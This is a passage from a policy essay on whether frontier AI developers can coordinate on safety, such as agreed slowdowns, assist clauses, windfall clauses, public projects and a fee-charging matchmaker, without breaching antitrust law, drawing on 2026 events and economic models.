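Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is an earlier attempt to reconcile cooperation with competition law, and focuses on European Union law. EU law can permit an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. That condition is hard to meet when safety measures protect people other than the customers. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised in better conditions. The chickens would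 have benefited, but the test was the benefit to consumers, who the authority estimated valued the improvements at €0.82 a kilogram, against a cost of €1.46.

The safety argument for AI monopoly is nearly the same as one the US Supreme Court rejected as a legal defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

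Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work this allows. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes for such work, with different degrees of protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but saw value in official guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the engineers' case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all.

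Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter would be quicker than a new law and easier to withdraw. But it doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Felstead therefore also considers legislation modelled on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing.

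### "Pacing the Frontier"

Of the forms of cooperation between developers, an agreed slowdown would do the most to ease the race, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

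Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
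3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz concludes from its share-sale filing that it won't carry out the rest unless the whole industry does. Most of the plan's effect therefore depends on others cooperating. The first step would make that cooperation easier, because the evaluators could tell each developer whether its rivals had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick detection of this kind lets rivals stop.

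OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division all responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

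The government was hostile to the companies' requests. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would keep challengers out. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that this was his personal opinion. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration was calling the request "moat-digging".

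On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one.

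On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord therefore gives some support to Amodei's first step and none to a slowdown.

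### Would an agreed slowdown be a cartel?

The suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere, because a slowdown could make them a lot of money. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $10 billion on its next model. If every developer agreed to halve that spending and none lost customers, each would be $5 billion better off that year. The agreement would give the companies the slack that a monopolist has, but it would not oblige them to spend the money on safety.

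A slowdown would look less like a cartel if the companies limited only the work that evaluators consider dangerous, left prices and ordinary products alone, let newcomers join on equal terms, and committed the savings to safety research. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks to use until Washington shows more leadership.

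A law would avoid the problem, because companies that slow down to obey a legal limit have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei (2026) moved towards this approach at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. A speed limit would set a minimum standard for the time companies take, and it would cover the internal work that a review before release misses.

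Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

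If Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, a domestic speed limit would use up the American lead before the work was finished. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei's first essay suggests, the limit could provide much of the benefit even if China didn't adopt one. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is much less than a common limit.

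### Promising to help the leader

A developer could also leave the race by joining the winner. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This would lengthen the leader's head start, as a merger would, but only when it mattered most. Until then, the public would keep the benefits of competition. OpenAI also has less reason to cut corners near the end if it really expects to help a careful rival instead of losing to one.

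OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions of its promise are met. It would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, then give up the profits its investors expected. Its managers would therefore have a strong incentive to doubt the competitor's chances or its values. The promise also doesn't bind other developers. If OpenAI started helping Anthropic, Google would still be racing, and antitrust officials would probably ask why two of the three or four frontier developers had joined forces. No developer has yet handed over its work in this way.

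### Sharing the winnings

The windfall clause leaves competitors separate but reduces how much of a very large profit the winner keeps. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustration, a company would donate nothing until its annual profit passed 0.1% of world output. It would then donate 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any profit above 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would donate $209 billion. Google's parent company made $100 billion in profit in 2024 and would have donated nothing.

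Bova and colleagues' model suggests that a promise to donate future profits could make a race less intense, if the companies value what the donations pay for. But the money would arrive only after a developer had won, so it can't pay for the safety work needed beforehand. A company may also find the promise much harder to keep once the profits are near.

OpenAI's old structure was the closest thing to a trial of a windfall clause. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when it expected far larger profits, it replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The nonprofit may still become very rich, but it is no longer entitled to everything above a fixed limit. A company could make the same change to any windfall clause it can renegotiate.

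### A cautious public developer

A government could build its own AI and run it more carefully than a company would. Its budget wouldn't depend on sales, so it could pay for safety that buyers can't see, publish the results, and show regulators what precautions cost. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public project could also lead private developers to slow down under some conditions.

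To have that effect on the race, the project would probably have to be near the frontier, which is extremely expensive. Anthropic alone has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. A government that spent so much might also want military or political power in return, and would then be one more competitor in the race. The objections to a single national project also apply here, though less strongly, because private developers would remain as a check.

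No government has tried this at the frontier. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, in 2025, but it was well behind the best commercial models. Such a project can contribute to public research without influencing how fast the leading companies develop their models. A public evaluator, such as the Commerce Department centre that tests companies' early models, costs far less and may do more to address hidden quality.

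### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Kapelko proposes to raise money for safety from competing AI developers, without a government forcing them to take part. A matchmaker would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries. Because sharing speeds up AI development and adds to the danger, the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed and spend the money on alignment research.

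Suppose two developers could raise their combined value by 20 by working together. Negotiating the deal themselves would cost them 12 in total, leaving each with a gain of 4. The matchmaker can arrange the deal for almost nothing, but charges a fee of 6 for the added danger. Each developer then gains 7, so both prefer the matchmaker, and the fee goes to alignment research.

If the deal is more dangerous and the fee is 15, each developer gains only 2.50 through the matchmaker and would do better to negotiate directly. Developers therefore have the most reason to hide the most harmful deals. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this from future deals, which works if those deals are valuable and cheating is easy to notice.

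The research fund is meant to get developers out of Tan's "suicide region", where they rush to deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. In the earlier example, deployment cost 10 and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. By Kapelko's condition, the region disappears once:

(1 − p) × 100 ≤ 10S/(1 − 2S)

Here p is the chance that the AGI is safe and S is the follower's share of its value. If the follower gets 20%, research has to raise p from 80% to about 97%. If the follower gets nothing, the region persists as long as there is any danger. The matchmaker would therefore also need commoditization, a windfall clause or some other way to share the AGI's value.

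The most serious objection, which Kapelko discusses at length, is that alignment research can also make AI more capable. If too much of the fund goes to such research, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and the matchmaker does more harm by arranging more deals. Someone would have to choose projects that improve safety without improving performance. This is Dafoe's strict definition of safety, and it is hard to apply in advance.

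The matchmaker, which nobody has tried, would also require competitors to exchange some of their most valuable secrets. That would raise the antitrust questions that already complicate much simpler safety talks.
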